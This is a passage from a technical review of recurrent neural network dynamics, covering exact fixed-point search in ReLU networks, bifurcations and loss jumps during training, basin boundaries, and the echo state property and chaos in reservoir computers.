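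In the two-state network, two groups of three neurons start these passages, one group for each direction. Torre and colleagues call them *kick neurons*. They are silent in the slow region and close to their activation threshold at its edge, where a little noise can switch them on. Silencing them, or removing the noise that reached them through other neurons, trapped the state in its slow region. Equivalent changes to unrelated neurons did not stop the switching, which is good evidence that the kick neurons cause it.

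The orbit appears abruptly during training. The networks first learn a single fixed point, become briefly unstable, and then develop the orbit. In all six networks examined in detail, this change coincided with a second drop in the training error. But Torre and colleagues kept only training runs that converged, so the results do not show how often training fails to produce an orbit.

### Choosing inputs for the search

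These networks suggest that researchers should compute fixed points at the inputs a network will receive in use, which sometimes include zero. *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* sets the input to zero to represent a period without movement or context signals, when the network's estimate of its position should not change.

Searching separately at each input takes little computation when there are few inputs. The sine-wave generator needs 51 searches, one for each input level. The decision network has six training values for each of its two kinds of evidence and two contexts, which gives 72 combinations, but those values are too far apart to locate the network's folds. A spacing of 0.005 over the same range would require 7,442 combinations, each searched from many starting states.

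A full grid is infeasible when there are many inputs. For the 100 random inputs in the networks of Torre and colleagues, even two values each would give about $10^{30}$ combinations. Sampling inputs from recorded use takes much less computation and avoids combinations that never occur, but it can miss rare inputs that create or remove an attractor.

A single reduced model can sometimes cover a range of inputs. Marraffa and colleagues treat the input as an extra variable that stays constant during each run, and fit one polynomial to runs at several input values. This worked for the frequency of the sine-wave generator. It failed for the relevant evidence in the decision network, because the fixed point they attached the curve to disappears in a fold bifurcation. They had to fit separate models for different values of the evidence.

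*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) studies networks that read a user's request one word at a time and classify its purpose. Searching for fixed points under each word in the vocabulary would be feasible, but a word normally lasts only one step, so the network has no time to settle at the corresponding fixed point.

Replacing the input with its average doesn't solve this problem. In the networks of Torre and colleagues, the average input is zero, and a search with zero input finds only the resting state. The orbit appears only when the networks run with the random input itself.

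## ReLU networks: listing every fixed point exactly

The fixed points of a ReLU network can be calculated exactly because the network's update rule is linear as long as the same units stay active. A search that minimizes speed, by contrast, needs a cut-off, and its results depend on where it starts.

Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, use the rule

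$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W\max(z_{t-1}, 0) + h.$$

The diagonal matrix $A$ carries over part of each unit's own value, $W$ connects the units to each other, and $h$ contains the biases and any constant input. A unit is active when its entry in $z$ is positive. Each choice of active units defines a region $\Omega$ of the state space. Inside it the rule becomes $z_t = W_\Omega z_{t-1} + h$, where $W_\Omega$ is $A$ plus the columns of $W$ that belong to active units. Each region therefore has one candidate fixed point,

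$$z^* = (I - W_\Omega)^{-1}h.$$

The candidate is a real fixed point only if it lies in the region whose linear rule produced it. Otherwise it is *virtual*, because that rule does not apply at the candidate's location. The eigenvalues of $W_\Omega$ determine whether a real fixed point is stable.

If $I - W_\Omega$ has no inverse, the region has either no fixed point or a continuum of them. For example, two units that each take the value 1 minus the other's activity have a line of fixed points from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The trained decision network only approximated such a line, with activity changing slowly along it.

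### Two units that inhibit each other

Consider the network

$$z_1 \mapsto \max(0,\, 1 - 2z_2), \qquad z_2 \mapsto \max(0,\, h_2 - 2z_1).$$

Here the ReLU comes last, so the formula applies to the net inputs, the values before the ReLU. There are four regions:

| Active units | Candidate net inputs at $h_2 = 0.4$ | Candidate net inputs at $h_2 = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.4), virtual | (1, 0.6), virtual |
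| Unit 1 | (1, −1.6), real | (1, −1.4), real |
| Unit 2 | (0.2, 0.4), virtual | (−0.2, 0.6), real |
| Both | (−0.07, 0.53), virtual | (0.07, 0.47), real |

Replacing negative values with zero gives the states. At $h_2 = 0.4$, the only stable state is (1, 0). At $h_2 = 0.6$, there is a second stable state at (0, 0.6), with an unstable fixed point between them near (0.07, 0.47).

The change happens at $h_2 = 0.5$. The net input to unit 1 is $1 - 2h_2$ at the candidate with only unit 2 active, and $(2h_2 - 1)/3$ at the candidate with both units active. Both expressions are zero at 0.5, where the two candidates meet on the boundary between their regions. Both candidates are virtual below 0.5 and real above it, a change called a *border-collision bifurcation*.

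A stable and an unstable fixed point appear together, as in a fold, but no eigenvalue passes through 1. The new stable state has two zero eigenvalues from the start, and the unstable point has eigenvalues 2 and −2. When the two points disappear, the network therefore slows only briefly near where they were. At $h_2 = 0.4999$, a run from (0, 0.4999) reaches (1, 0) in 13 steps, while the tanh neuron with $a = 2$ takes about 370 steps when its input is equally far past the fold.

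Listing the fixed points still misses an attractor. At $h_2 = 0.6$, a network started from zero activity, the most obvious starting state, alternates forever between (0, 0) and (1, 0.6). This stable cycle also appears at $h_2 = 0.5$.

### Jumping between regions

A network of $M$ units has $2^M$ regions, or about a million for 20 units. A cycle of $k$ steps can pass through roughly $2^{Mk}$ sequences of regions. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues avoid checking them all with an algorithm called SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points). For each cycle length $k$, with $k = 1$ for fixed points, it works as follows:

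1. Pick $k$ regions at random.
2. Solve the linear equation for the cycle that would pass through them.
3. Check whether each point lies in its assumed region. If so, and the cycle is new, save it.
4. If not, take the regions where the points actually lie as the next guess, and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of failed guesses, restart from random regions. Stop after a set number of restarts without a new cycle.

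For a two-step cycle that goes from region $\Omega_1$ to $\Omega_2$ and back, the equation gives

$$z = (I - W_{\Omega_2}W_{\Omega_1})^{-1}(I + W_{\Omega_2})\,h.$$

The eigenvalues of the product $W_{\Omega_2}W_{\Omega_1}$ decide the cycle's stability.

In the two-unit network at $h_2 = 0.6$, a search for fixed points that starts with no active units gets the candidate (1, 0.6). Both values are positive, so the search moves to the region with both units active and finds the unstable point on its second attempt. At $h_2 = 0.4$, the same start fails because the search alternates endlessly between the region with both units active and the region with only unit 2 active. Only a start in the region with only unit 1 active finds the stable state, so finding it takes four random starts on average.

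### What the running time depends on

SCYFI's general guarantee comes from its random restarts, which eventually try every region. With 20 units, it takes about 4.8 million restarts to have a 99% chance of starting in a particular region at least once. Checking every region would take only about a million solutions, so the guarantee doesn't explain why jumping helps.

A stronger theorem covers two special cases. In one, all weights and biases are non-negative and every candidate lies in the same region, so the search needs at most two attempts. In the other, the candidates occupy a small number of regions, and the search time grows at most linearly with that number. But in both cases, the norms of $A$ and $W$ must add up to less than 1. This makes the network contract to a single fixed point, which simply running it would find, so the theorem doesn't cover networks with several attractors.

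In tests, SCYFI performed much better than its general guarantee. In two-unit networks, the number of attempts needed to find at least one cycle grew about linearly with the cycle's length, although the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. For larger networks, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues built in a known fixed point and counted the regions SCYFI searched before finding it. With weights of typical size, this count grew roughly with the square of the number of units. More than 95% of 361 trained networks had weight norms in the range the team treated as typical. Unusually large weights made the search slower.

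These tests measure the time to find one object, which is a poor guide to how long it takes to find them all. In high dimensions there is usually no complete list to compare against. The counting rule used on the three-bit memory gives a partial check here too. If activity stays bounded, the signs of $\det(I - W_\Omega)$ at the real fixed points must add up to 1. At $h_2 = 0.6$ the signs are +, + and −, which do add up to 1.

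### Networks with fewer regions

Some networks have so few regions that a complete list is practical. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that one can find every fixed point of a ReLU network with $N$ units and a weight matrix of rank $R$ by solving a set of small linear systems. The number of systems grows as $N^R$, because the feedback varies along only $R$ directions and the boundaries between regions cut that $R$-dimensional space into relatively few pieces. With 100 units and rank 2, there are at most 5,051 pieces, compared with about $10^{30}$ combinations of active units.

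Another design applies ReLU to only $P$ of the units and leaves the rest linear, which gives $2^P$ regions however many units there are. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) notes that surprisingly few nonlinear units were enough to reproduce complex chaotic systems. With six nonlinear units, solving 64 linear equations, one per region, gives every fixed point. Cycles are still harder to find, because the number of possible sequences of regions grows exponentially with their length, and any search has to stop at some maximum length.

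### Jumps in the loss during training

A network can pass through bifurcations during training because its weights change. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues ran SCYFI on the weights at successive stages of training to see whether these bifurcations explain sudden jumps in the *loss*, the error that training is meant to reduce.

Gradient training adjusts each weight according to how strongly it affects the loss, and this effect can become very large near a bifurcation. For example, a single active unit with the rule $x \mapsto ax + 1$ has a fixed point at $1/(1-a)$, which is 10 at $a = 0.9$ and 100 at $a = 0.99$. The fixed point's sensitivity to $a$ is $1/(1-a)^2$, which rises from 100 to 10,000 between those values. As $a$ approaches 1 from below, the fixed point goes to infinity. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues prove that the gradient grows without limit whenever a stable fixed point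 or cycle disappears this way.

They also state that the gradient vanishes at a border collision, but their proof supports this only for the weights that carry the signal of the unit whose value reaches zero. In the two-unit network, the state $(0, h_2)$ still changes one-for-one with $h_2$ at the collision, so a loss that depends on unit 2 can still have a nonzero gradient there.

In a small experiment, a network was trained to reproduce a 16-step cycle by changing only two of its parameters. The bifurcation curves lay along the cliffs in the loss surface, and in both example runs the loss jumped as training crossed a curve.

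A larger model, with six state variables, 20 hidden ReLU units and 272 parameters, learned the spiking of a rodent cortical neuron and represented the spikes as a stable 39-step cycle. Its loss jumped several times during training. At the jump examined in detail, the same kind of bifurcation as in the single-unit example made the activity diverge towards minus infinity, and the network lost the spiking behaviour it had learned. In a model trained on a simulated neuron, a border collision caused the jump in loss.

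This is good evidence that bifurcations caused the jumps they examined. It doesn't show how often bifurcations occur without causing a jump. Whether a border collision causes one depends on the dynamics on either side of the border.

*Generalized teacher forcing* can prevent the exploding gradients. During training, it replaces each state with a mixture of the network's own state and one inferred from the data, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. This multiplies every Jacobian by $1-\alpha$. If the norms of $A$ and $W$ add up to $r > 1$, any $\alpha$ between $1 - 1/r$ and 1 (between ½ and 1 for $r = 2$) keeps the products of Jacobians from having an eigenvalue of 1. But the proof applies only while the data are guiding the network. When the network runs freely, its Jacobians are no longer scaled down, so smooth training doesn't guarantee that it has the right attractors.

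### A sudden improvement without a bifurcation

The loss can also drop abruptly when no attractor appears or disappears. Dinc and colleagues show this with their one-variable ghost model, $\dot\kappa = r + \kappa^2$, trained to output 0 for a time $T$ and then 1 until $2T$. The output switches when $\kappa$ escapes, at time $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$. The loss is the total time for which the output is wrong:

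$$L(r) = \begin{cases} \left|\,T - \dfrac{\pi}{2\sqrt r}\,\right| & \text{if } r \ge r^*/4, \\[2mm] T & \text{if } r < r^*/4, \end{cases} \qquad r^* = \frac{\pi^2}{4T^2}.$$

The best value of $r$ is $r^*$. The loss is nearly flat when $r$ is much larger, so training progresses slowly there, but the loss falls steeply close to $r^*$. In a run with $T = 100$ that started at $10r^*$, the loss dropped suddenly after about 1,500 training steps. Since $r$ stayed positive throughout, the model had no fixed points before or after the drop.

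Below $r^*/4$ the output never switches during the trial. Small changes in $r$ then make no difference to the loss, and learning stops. Near the optimum, the gradient is steep enough for one step to carry $r$ into this no-learning zone if the learning rate is above

$$\alpha^* = \frac{3\pi^4}{32\,T^5}.$$

For $T = 100$ this is about $9 \times 10^{-10}$. If the loss is averaged over the trial, the limit is proportional to $1/T^4$, like the learning rate in the earlier model of a stored delay.

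Dinc and colleagues found the same behaviour in networks of 100 tanh neurons with rank-one weights. At a low learning rate, a ghost formed and the loss fell while the number of fixed points stayed at one. At a higher rate, a fold created new fixed points and the gradient fell almost to zero. Of 100 networks trained at a high rate, 48 ended up in the no-learning zone. Making their outputs less confident, so they switched more gradually between 0 and 1, restored a usable gradient and let the networks relearn the task.

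Both mechanisms can occur in one training run. A network that had to remember a cue through a delay first went through a bifurcation that gave it an attractor for each answer. The loss then dropped a second time when two ghosts formed and delayed the response. Comparing the fixed points before and after each drop can distinguish the two mechanisms, which the loss curve alone cannot do.

### Drawing the boundary between basins

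In the two-unit network at $h_2 = 0.6$, the lines $z_1 = 0.07$ and $z_2 = 0.47$ divide the possible states into four rectangles. One is the basin of (1, 0), another is the basin of (0, 0.6), and states in the remaining two converge to the alternating cycle. The unstable fixed point lies where the lines cross and repels nearby states in every direction. The other states on the lines approach one of two saddle cycles, one of which alternates between (0.07, 0) and (1, 0.47).

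A saddle's *stable manifold* is the set of states that converge to it, and its *unstable manifold* is the set of states that converge to it when time runs backwards. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025) build both one region at a time. They first find a saddle with SCYFI. In the saddle's region, the stable manifold is a flat surface through the saddle, spanned by the eigenvectors with eigenvalues inside the unit circle. They sample points on this surface and run them backwards into neighbouring regions. In each new region they fit a flat or curved piece through the points, and repeat this until no new regions appear. For the unstable manifold, they use the other eigenvectors and run the points forwards.

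A backward step is difficult because the units that were active one step earlier are unknown. The algorithm picks a candidate region, solves for the earlier state and runs that state forwards as a check. If the check fails, it tries the region that contains the solution, then others.

The method requires every state to have exactly one predecessor. The two-unit network does not meet this requirement because it sends many states to (1, 0). For some models, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that keeps the determinants of the Jacobians positive. Applying the penalty to only 1% of the regions was almost enough to make the whole network reversible. Because of this penalty, some of their results describe networks trained to suit the analysis.

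They tested the method on four trained models:

| Training data | Size of the model | What the boundary or manifold showed |
|---|---|---|
| A damped oscillator with two resting states | 2 variables, 10 ReLU units | The boundary matched the flow of the original system |
| A choice between two options | 15 variables, 6 with ReLU | The two attractors were about equally far from the boundary, at 0.34 and 0.32 |
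| The Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system | 3 variables, 20 ReLU units | The manifolds of a saddle resembled those of the original equations, though the training data covered only the chaotic attractor |
| The voltage of a cortical neuron | 25 variables, 6 with ReLU | The boundary separated a resting state from a 38-step spiking cycle |

In the neuron model, the resting state was 1.2 from the boundary and the lowest point of the spiking cycle was 2.3 away. Starting the spiking from rest could therefore take a smaller disturbance, in the right direction, than stopping it from that lowest point.

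Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues checked the manifolds in high dimensions by measuring how close states on them came to the saddle, compared with random states. In the choice model, 95% of random states stayed relatively farther from the saddle than any sampled state on the computed boundary. In the neuron model, only 76% did, so its boundary is less certain.

### Chaos from crossing manifolds

The same surfaces can reveal chaos. If the stable and unstable manifolds of one saddle cross at a point other than the saddle itself, called a *homoclinic point*, a trajectory can leave the saddle and return to it. Each step maps this crossing to another, so there are infinitely many, and the manifolds fold back and forth between them. A theorem by Smale and Birkhoff shows that chaotic motion exists if the manifolds cross cleanly rather than merely touch.

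Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues found these crossings in a two-variable network and confirmed them by separately calculating the network's largest Lyapunov exponent, which was positive over a range of biases, as expected. In general, though, a crossing proves only that some trajectories are chaotic. These trajectories may be unstable, in which case a typical run would move irregularly for a while and then settle on an ordinary fixed point.

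In a model of a human heartbeat recording, they found a crossing between the manifolds of two different saddles and took it as confirmation of chaos in the signal. That conclusion is too strong, because such a crossing implies chaos only if there is also a connection back to the first saddle, and even then the chaos would be in the trained model and not necessarily in the heart.

The algorithm can find crossings in a chaotic network but cannot represent the whole manifold, which folds at ever finer scales. It also relies on SCYFI to find the relevant saddles. If SCYFI misses one, the basin map may lack a boundary, with no sign of an error.

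### Inputs that keep changing

Each constant input has its own exact list of fixed points, but these lists do not determine what the network does when the input changes. Suppose $h_2$ in the two-unit network alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. The state (1, 0) remains stable, but if the network starts at (0, 0.6) and $h_2$ starts at 0.4, the network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 0.6). If $h_2$ stayed at 0.4, this alternation would stop within a few steps.

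If the input repeats, cycles can still be calculated exactly by using the appropriate $h$ at each step of the cycle equation and searching for cycles whose length is a multiple of the input's period. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues point out that any network with inputs can be rewritten as one without them by making the source of the input part of the state. SCYFI could then search the combined system only if the source also follows a known, piecewise-linear rule. Speech and sensor readings follow no known rule of this kind and never repeat exactly, so no finite set of equations would give all the network's stable responses.

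## Echo state networks: counting the stable responses to a changing signal

Fixed points do not show where a network goes when its input keeps changing. But we can start copies of the network from different states, give them the same signal, and count how many different paths they end up following.

The number of stable responses to a changing signal is central to *echo state networks*, the type of reservoir computer that Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2001. Training adjusts only the output weights, so the trained network works only if a signal produces the same states in use as it did in training. The effect of the network's starting state therefore has to fade.

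### Forgetting the starting state

A network has the *echo state property* if its input history alone determines its state. The rule $x \mapsto x/2 + u$ is a simple example. After many steps, the state is the latest input plus half the one before, a quarter of the one before that, and so on. The starting value's contribution halves at every step and soon has no noticeable effect.

The usual test is to start two copies of a network in different states, feed them the same signal, and check whether their states converge. *Ensemble Reservoir Computing for Physical Systems* (2026) points out that passing this test does not guarantee that the state depends only on the input. For example, if the state at time $t$ is $u_t\cos t + e^{-t}x_0$, where $u_t$ is the input and $x_0$ is the starting state, two copies converge, but their common state depends on $t$ as well as on the input.

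A stricter definition uses *entire solutions*, which are sequences of states that obey the update rule at every step, from the infinite past to the infinite future. Fadera (2025), in *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks*, says a network has the echo state property if every input sequence has exactly one entire solution. One can also define the property for a single signal.

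This definition can give a misleading answer. Ceni and colleagues discuss the rule

$$x \mapsto \tanh\!\left(\frac{v\,x}{1+|x|}\right),$$

where the signal $v$ is 2/3 before time zero and 3/2 from then on. Before time zero, every state shrinks towards zero. A nonzero state would therefore need larger and larger predecessors, which would eventually fall outside the range from −1 to 1. Only $x = 0$ has a complete past, so the signal has exactly one entire solution. But from time zero onwards, zero is unstable, and every other starting value leads to about 0.41 or −0.41. The rule has the echo state property for this signal and still has two possible outcomes.

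### What the echo index counts

Ceni and colleagues therefore count only *uniformly attracting entire solutions*. Such a solution is a path that follows the rule at every step and attracts all nearby states within a time that does not depend on when they start. It corresponds to a stable fixed point, but it moves with the input. The zero solution above does not qualify because nearby states move away from it after time zero.

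The echo index is the number of these paths, provided that they stay a minimum distance apart and together attract almost every starting state. The exceptions lie on the boundaries between basins, and a randomly chosen starting state has zero probability of being one of them. If a random starting state has a nonzero probability of leading to chaos, the index is undefined.

The echo index counts responses, which can outnumber attractors. The neuron with self-weight −2 has one attractor, a cycle between 0.96 and −0.96. Two copies of it that start with opposite signs will always have opposite signs, so the index is 2.

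When the input changes over time, the boundary between basins moves too. Ceni and colleagues examined a two-neuron network whose input switches at random between two values, and proved that every such input sequence has at least two stable responses. In one simulation, two runs started from states $10^{-11}$ apart, stayed close for about 230 steps, and then went to different responses.

### Weak signals, strong signals and weak connections

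The three main results use the same argument. Suppose no allowed input can push the state out of some bounded, convex region, and every step multiplies the distance between any two states in it by at most $\mu < 1$. If two responses in the region were a distance $d$ apart now, they would have been at least $d/\mu^k$ apart $k$ steps ago. If $d$ were positive, this would exceed the size of the region for large $k$, so $d$ must be zero and the region holds exactly one response.

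To see why the first section's result for weak signals holds, take a stable point $x^*$ under a constant input, and assume that each step multiplies the distance to $x^*$ by at most $M < 1$ for all states within a radius $\delta$. A small change in the input moves the next state by at most $\gamma$, so a state within $\delta$ of $x^*$ lands within $M\delta + \gamma$ of it. If $\gamma < (1-M)\delta$, the state cannot leave this region. For signals close enough to the constant input, distances between states in the region still shrink, so the region has one response, which stays within $\gamma/(1-M)$ of $x^*$. A network with $n$ such points has at least $n$ responses.

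The distance to $x^*$ has to shrink at every step, which is stricter than requiring all eigenvalues to be inside the unit circle. For example, the rule from the first section that replaces $(a,b)$ with $(2b,0)$ has only zero eigenvalues, but it doubles some distances on the first step. Ceni and colleagues expect the result to extend to ordinary stable fixed points.

A strong signal leaves only one response because it saturates the neurons, which brings the slopes of their activation functions, and therefore the Jacobian, close to zero. If the input saturates every neuron strongly enough, each step shrinks the distance between any two network states, whatever the recurrent weights are.

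This guarantee requires every neuron to receive input that never comes close to cancelling out. With a single input channel, the signal must therefore stay far from zero, which rules out even a large sine wave because it keeps crossing zero. The requirement can also be stricter than necessary. For the tanh neuron with $a = 2$ and no bias, inputs must exceed 2.88 in absolute value at every step, although a constant input just beyond the fold at 0.533 already leaves only one response.

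The third result is a condition on the weights that applies to every signal. The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if this value is below 1 for the recurrent weights, every step shrinks the distance between any two states. If the network feeds its output back into itself, the weights in this condition must include the feedback.

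Developers usually adjust the *spectral radius* instead, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. Wainrib and Galtier (2014), in *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent*, note that in large random networks the largest singular value is about twice the spectral radius, so the guarantee covers only spectral radii below ½. Between ½ and 1, networks usually have one response, but a spectral radius in this range does not guarantee it. Above 1, the property fails for zero input because the resting state is unstable. Developers sometimes set the spectral radius above 1 to get a longer memory, and the number of responses then depends on the signal.

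### The same weights with a different count

A change in the typical input level can therefore raise or lower the number of responses without any change in the weights. Take the neuron with $a = 2$ and a bias of −0.8, and let the input vary by up to 0.2 around its average:

| Average input | Range of total bias | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 to −0.6 | One, low |
| 0.8 | −0.2 to 0.2 | Two |
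| 1.6 | 0.6 to 1.0 | One, high |

Tests at an average input of 0 would miss the second response that appears at 0.8, no matter how many signals and starting states they covered.

The size of the fluctuations matters as well. Ceni and colleagues simulated the neuron $x \mapsto \tanh(1.01x + wu)$, where $u$ is a new random number between −1 and 1 at each step. Without input, it has stable states at about 0.17 and −0.17, and both survive any constant input up to the fold near 0.0007. Ten runs from different starting states, all with the same random signal, gave these results:

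| Input strength $w$ | Stable responses | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | Two | Each stays near one of the former stable states |
| 0.01 | One | Switches between the ghosts of the two states |
| 0.05 | One | Wanders around zero |

At $w = 0.0006$, the input never reaches the fold, so both responses must persist. The two counts of one response describe the runs but do not strictly satisfy the definition, because an endless random signal contains stretches of any length in which the input stays close to zero. Copies that start when such a stretch begins can remain apart until it ends, so no fixed time is long enough for convergence from every starting time.

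Rare large inputs can also reduce the number of stable responses to one. Ceni and colleagues prove that, if every neuron receives input, changing only the inputs in the distant past and future can turn any signal with several responses into a signal with a single response. In practice, a long enough burst of saturating inputs brings all copies of the network close together, and they will usually follow the same response afterwards. A network that uses several responses as a memory would then lose what it had stored.

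Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems*, prove without any contraction condition that the number of solutions is stable for "generic" inputs. Their count includes unstable solutions, so it can differ from the echo index. They also conclude that reservoirs do not generate chaos of their own. But "generic" is a topological term, and a generic set of signals can have probability zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out chaos under the signals a particular network receives.

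### When a second response is a fault

Some tasks need more than one stable response. Ceni and colleagues trained a 500-neuron network that receives two continuous signals and must output one of them. A brief pulse on either of two other channels sets which signal it must output. Each kind of pulse arrives with a probability of 0.01 per step, so the network has to remember the latest pulse for about 50 steps on average. A second output feeds back into the network and holds +1 or −1 to record which signal is selected.

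After training, they removed the pulses and ran the network from 100 random starting states with the same two signals. Every run converged to one of two responses, one for each context, as the task requires. This is good numerical evidence that there are no other stable responses, but not proof, since 100 random starts have about a 37% chance of missing a basin that fills 1% of the state space.

A second stable response is a fault if the task has only one correct output for each signal, as in most forecasting. The output then depends on the starting state or a past disturbance, and the output weights may never have been trained on the states in the second response. Fadera notes that earlier studies traced errors in trained echo state networks to untrained attractors, and that these errors tend to last longer when the output is continuous than when the network classifies discrete inputs.

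A network can also have too few responses. If the two signals in the context task became strong enough to saturate every neuron, the two responses would merge and the network could no longer remember the context. The echo index should be compared with the number of different answers the task requires for the same signal, which is one for forecasting, two for the context task and $N$ for addition modulo $N$.

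### How long each input lasts

The number of stable responses can depend on the order and duration of the inputs as well as their values. Suppose the tanh neuron with $a = 2$ and no bias receives inputs of 0.6 and −0.6. Both values are beyond the fold, so holding either one constant leaves only one stable state. But if the input changes sign at every step, the neuron can stay high or low indefinitely, because one step is too short to carry it past the ghost of the vanished stable state. There are still two stable responses when each sign lasts 13 steps, but only one when each lasts 14.

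In *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, Ashwin and Ceni (2023) study this effect in networks that switch between a few input values, each with a finite number of stable fixed points. If every value lasts long enough, the state nearly settles at a fixed point before the next change, then moves towards the new fixed point whose basin it is in. Each distinct chain of fixed points visited this way gives a separate response, so the number of chains is a lower bound on the echo index. If one of the values has a single fixed point that attracts every state, all the chains merge and the index is one.

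For shorter repetitions, the fixed points don't reliably predict the number of stable responses. Ashwin and Ceni construct two rules that each have one attracting fixed point but produce infinitely many stable responses when they alternate at every step. In their simulations, repeating each rule twice before switching seemed enough to restore a single response.

Their neural network example has two neurons and two input values. The network has two stable states under the first value and only one under the second. About 30 repetitions of the second value are enough to move every state into the lower half of the state space. If the second value can repeat more than 30 times, the network eventually has one response. With fewer repetitions, the network can have two responses, as long as the first value lasts long enough in between for the upper state to recover.

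Ashwin and Ceni estimated the number of stable responses by running the network from 50 starting states and grouping the final states into clusters. Runs of 100 steps were too short for the states to converge. Runs of 1,000 steps sometimes showed two responses where longer runs showed one, because two responses may merge only after a rare sequence of inputs. In the neuron with inputs of 0.6 and −0.6, if a coin flip decides each sign, the responses would usually merge after about 13 equal signs in a row, which takes several thousand steps on average. A second response seen in a short test may therefore be temporary, but it can still cause errors while it lasts.

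### Inputs that suppress chaos

Chaos can also keep a network's response dependent on its starting state. Large random networks with strong connections are often chaotic without input, but an input can suppress the chaos. In *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009) simulated a network of 1,000 neurons, giving each an oscillating input with the same frequency but its own random phase. With a weak 4 Hz input (amplitude 0.04), the response mixed oscillation and chaos. At an amplitude of 0.2, the chaos disappeared and the network followed the input exactly.

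The amplitude needed to eliminate chaos depends on the input's frequency. An amplitude of 0.2 was enough only between about 3 and 7 Hz, whereas at 20 Hz it had to reach 0.44. A network that isn't chaotic when tested within that range could therefore become chaotic if the signal sped up or slowed down, even at the same amplitude.

Wainrib and Galtier show that an input can stabilize the networks they study but never destabilize them, because it lowers the average slope of the neurons' response curves. With a sine-wave input, the weights could reach about 1.6 times the usual limit before the network became unstable. But the result depends on the neurons' response curves being steepest when the network is at rest. If a bias holds a neuron on a flat part of its curve, an input can strengthen the feedback.

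The input must also reach enough neurons. Takasu and Aoyagi (2023), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, gave random input to only some of the neurons in a strongly chaotic network. A strong enough input suppressed the chaos when 60% of the neurons received it, but no input strength was enough at 40%. In a more weakly chaotic network, the threshold was only about 7%. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) finds that even an input shared by every neuron must be much stronger to suppress chaos in networks with strong inhibition, because the inhibition cancels most of it.

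### Inputs that start chaos

In networks with gates, a constant input can do the opposite. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* studies an output gate, which multiplies each neuron's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the network's activity. A disturbance can therefore spread through the neurons' outputs and through their gates. The effect through a gate is proportional to the output it multiplies, so it is zero when the neurons are silent. An input that makes the neurons active allows disturbances to spread through the gates as well.

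With sensitive gates, a constant random input turned a quiet, stable network chaotic. The same input suppressed chaos in a network with stronger recurrent connections. A stronger input therefore may not always make a recurrent network more predictable.

The theory also describes a range of weights in which a network without input has a stable resting state but can behave chaotically for a long time before it settles there. Larger networks take longer to settle, and a run that is too short would make the chaos look permanent.

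### What the Lyapunov exponent can and cannot detect

For a network under a particular signal, the Lyapunov exponent is called *conditional* and compares two almost identical copies that receive the same input:

$$\lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty}\ \lim_{\|d(0)\|\to 0}\ \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{\|d(T)\|}{\|d(0)\|},$$

where $d(T)$ is the difference between their states after $T$ steps. To estimate it, *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* tracks several small disturbances at once and makes them perpendicular again at every step, because otherwise they would all turn towards the direction that grows fastest.

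An input that suppresses chaos changes the exponent from positive to negative, and one that starts chaos makes it positive. The same weights can give either sign, so the exponent has to be computed separately for each kind of signal.

In larger networks, as in the cubic equation in the first section, a negative exponent describes only one response and cannot show how many others exist. *Attractor-merging Crises and Intermittency in Reservoir Computing* (2025) describes a tanh network in which two mirror-image responses to the same weak sine wave coexist. Both appear even when every run starts from zero activity, as long as the runs begin half a cycle apart. As the recurrent weights get stronger, the two responses merge and the network switches between them irregularly.

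Takasu and Aoyagi acknowledge that a negative exponent does not guarantee a single response, but they report that the two always coincided in their simulations of large, random, untrained networks. This result is weak evidence about networks trained to remember something, because training can be designed to create several stable responses.

A more reliable check is to compute the exponent and also run the network from many different starting states with the same signal, repeating both at the input levels and speeds expected in use. This matters most for networks tuned to the edge of chaos. Roig, Muñoz and Morales (2026), in *Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations*, varied the strength of the recurrent connections in a reservoir and found that the reservoir predicted a chaotic signal best when the exponent was just below zero. Because the exponent of a network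 tuned this way is already close to zero, it could become positive if the input is weaker in use than it was in training.

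## Reservoir computers trained on chaotic systems: attractors nobody trained

Most of the reservoir computers in the previous section received a signal from outside. A reservoir computer can also generate a signal by itself if its developers train it to reproduce its input and then replace that input with the network's own output. When this works, the network behaves like the system that produced the training signal, but it can also have attractors that did not appear in that signal.

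### From open loop to closed loop

A widely used design comes from Lu, Hunt and Ott's *Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning* (2018). While the network receives a signal $u(t)$, its state $r$ follows

$$\dot r = \gamma\,[-r + \tanh(Mr + \sigma W_{in}u)].$$

The random matrix $M$ connects the neurons to each other, and the random matrix $W_{in}$ brings in the signal. The constants $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ set the input strength and the speed. Training changes none of these. After a warm-up period, the developers record the state and the signal together and look for a matrix $W_{out}$ that converts one into the other:

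$$W_{out}\,q(r(t)) \approx u(t),$$

where $q(r)$ lists the activity of every neuron and its square. *Ridge regression* finds this matrix by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. If the columns of $X$ are the recorded values of $q(r)$ and the columns of $Y$ are the matching values of the signal, the solution is

$$W_{out} = YX^\top(XX^\top + \beta I)^{-1},$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

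So far the network runs in *open loop*, driven from outside. In *closed loop*, the readout replaces the signal:

$$\dot r = \gamma\,[-r + \tanh(Mr + \sigma W_{in}W_{out}\,q(r))].$$

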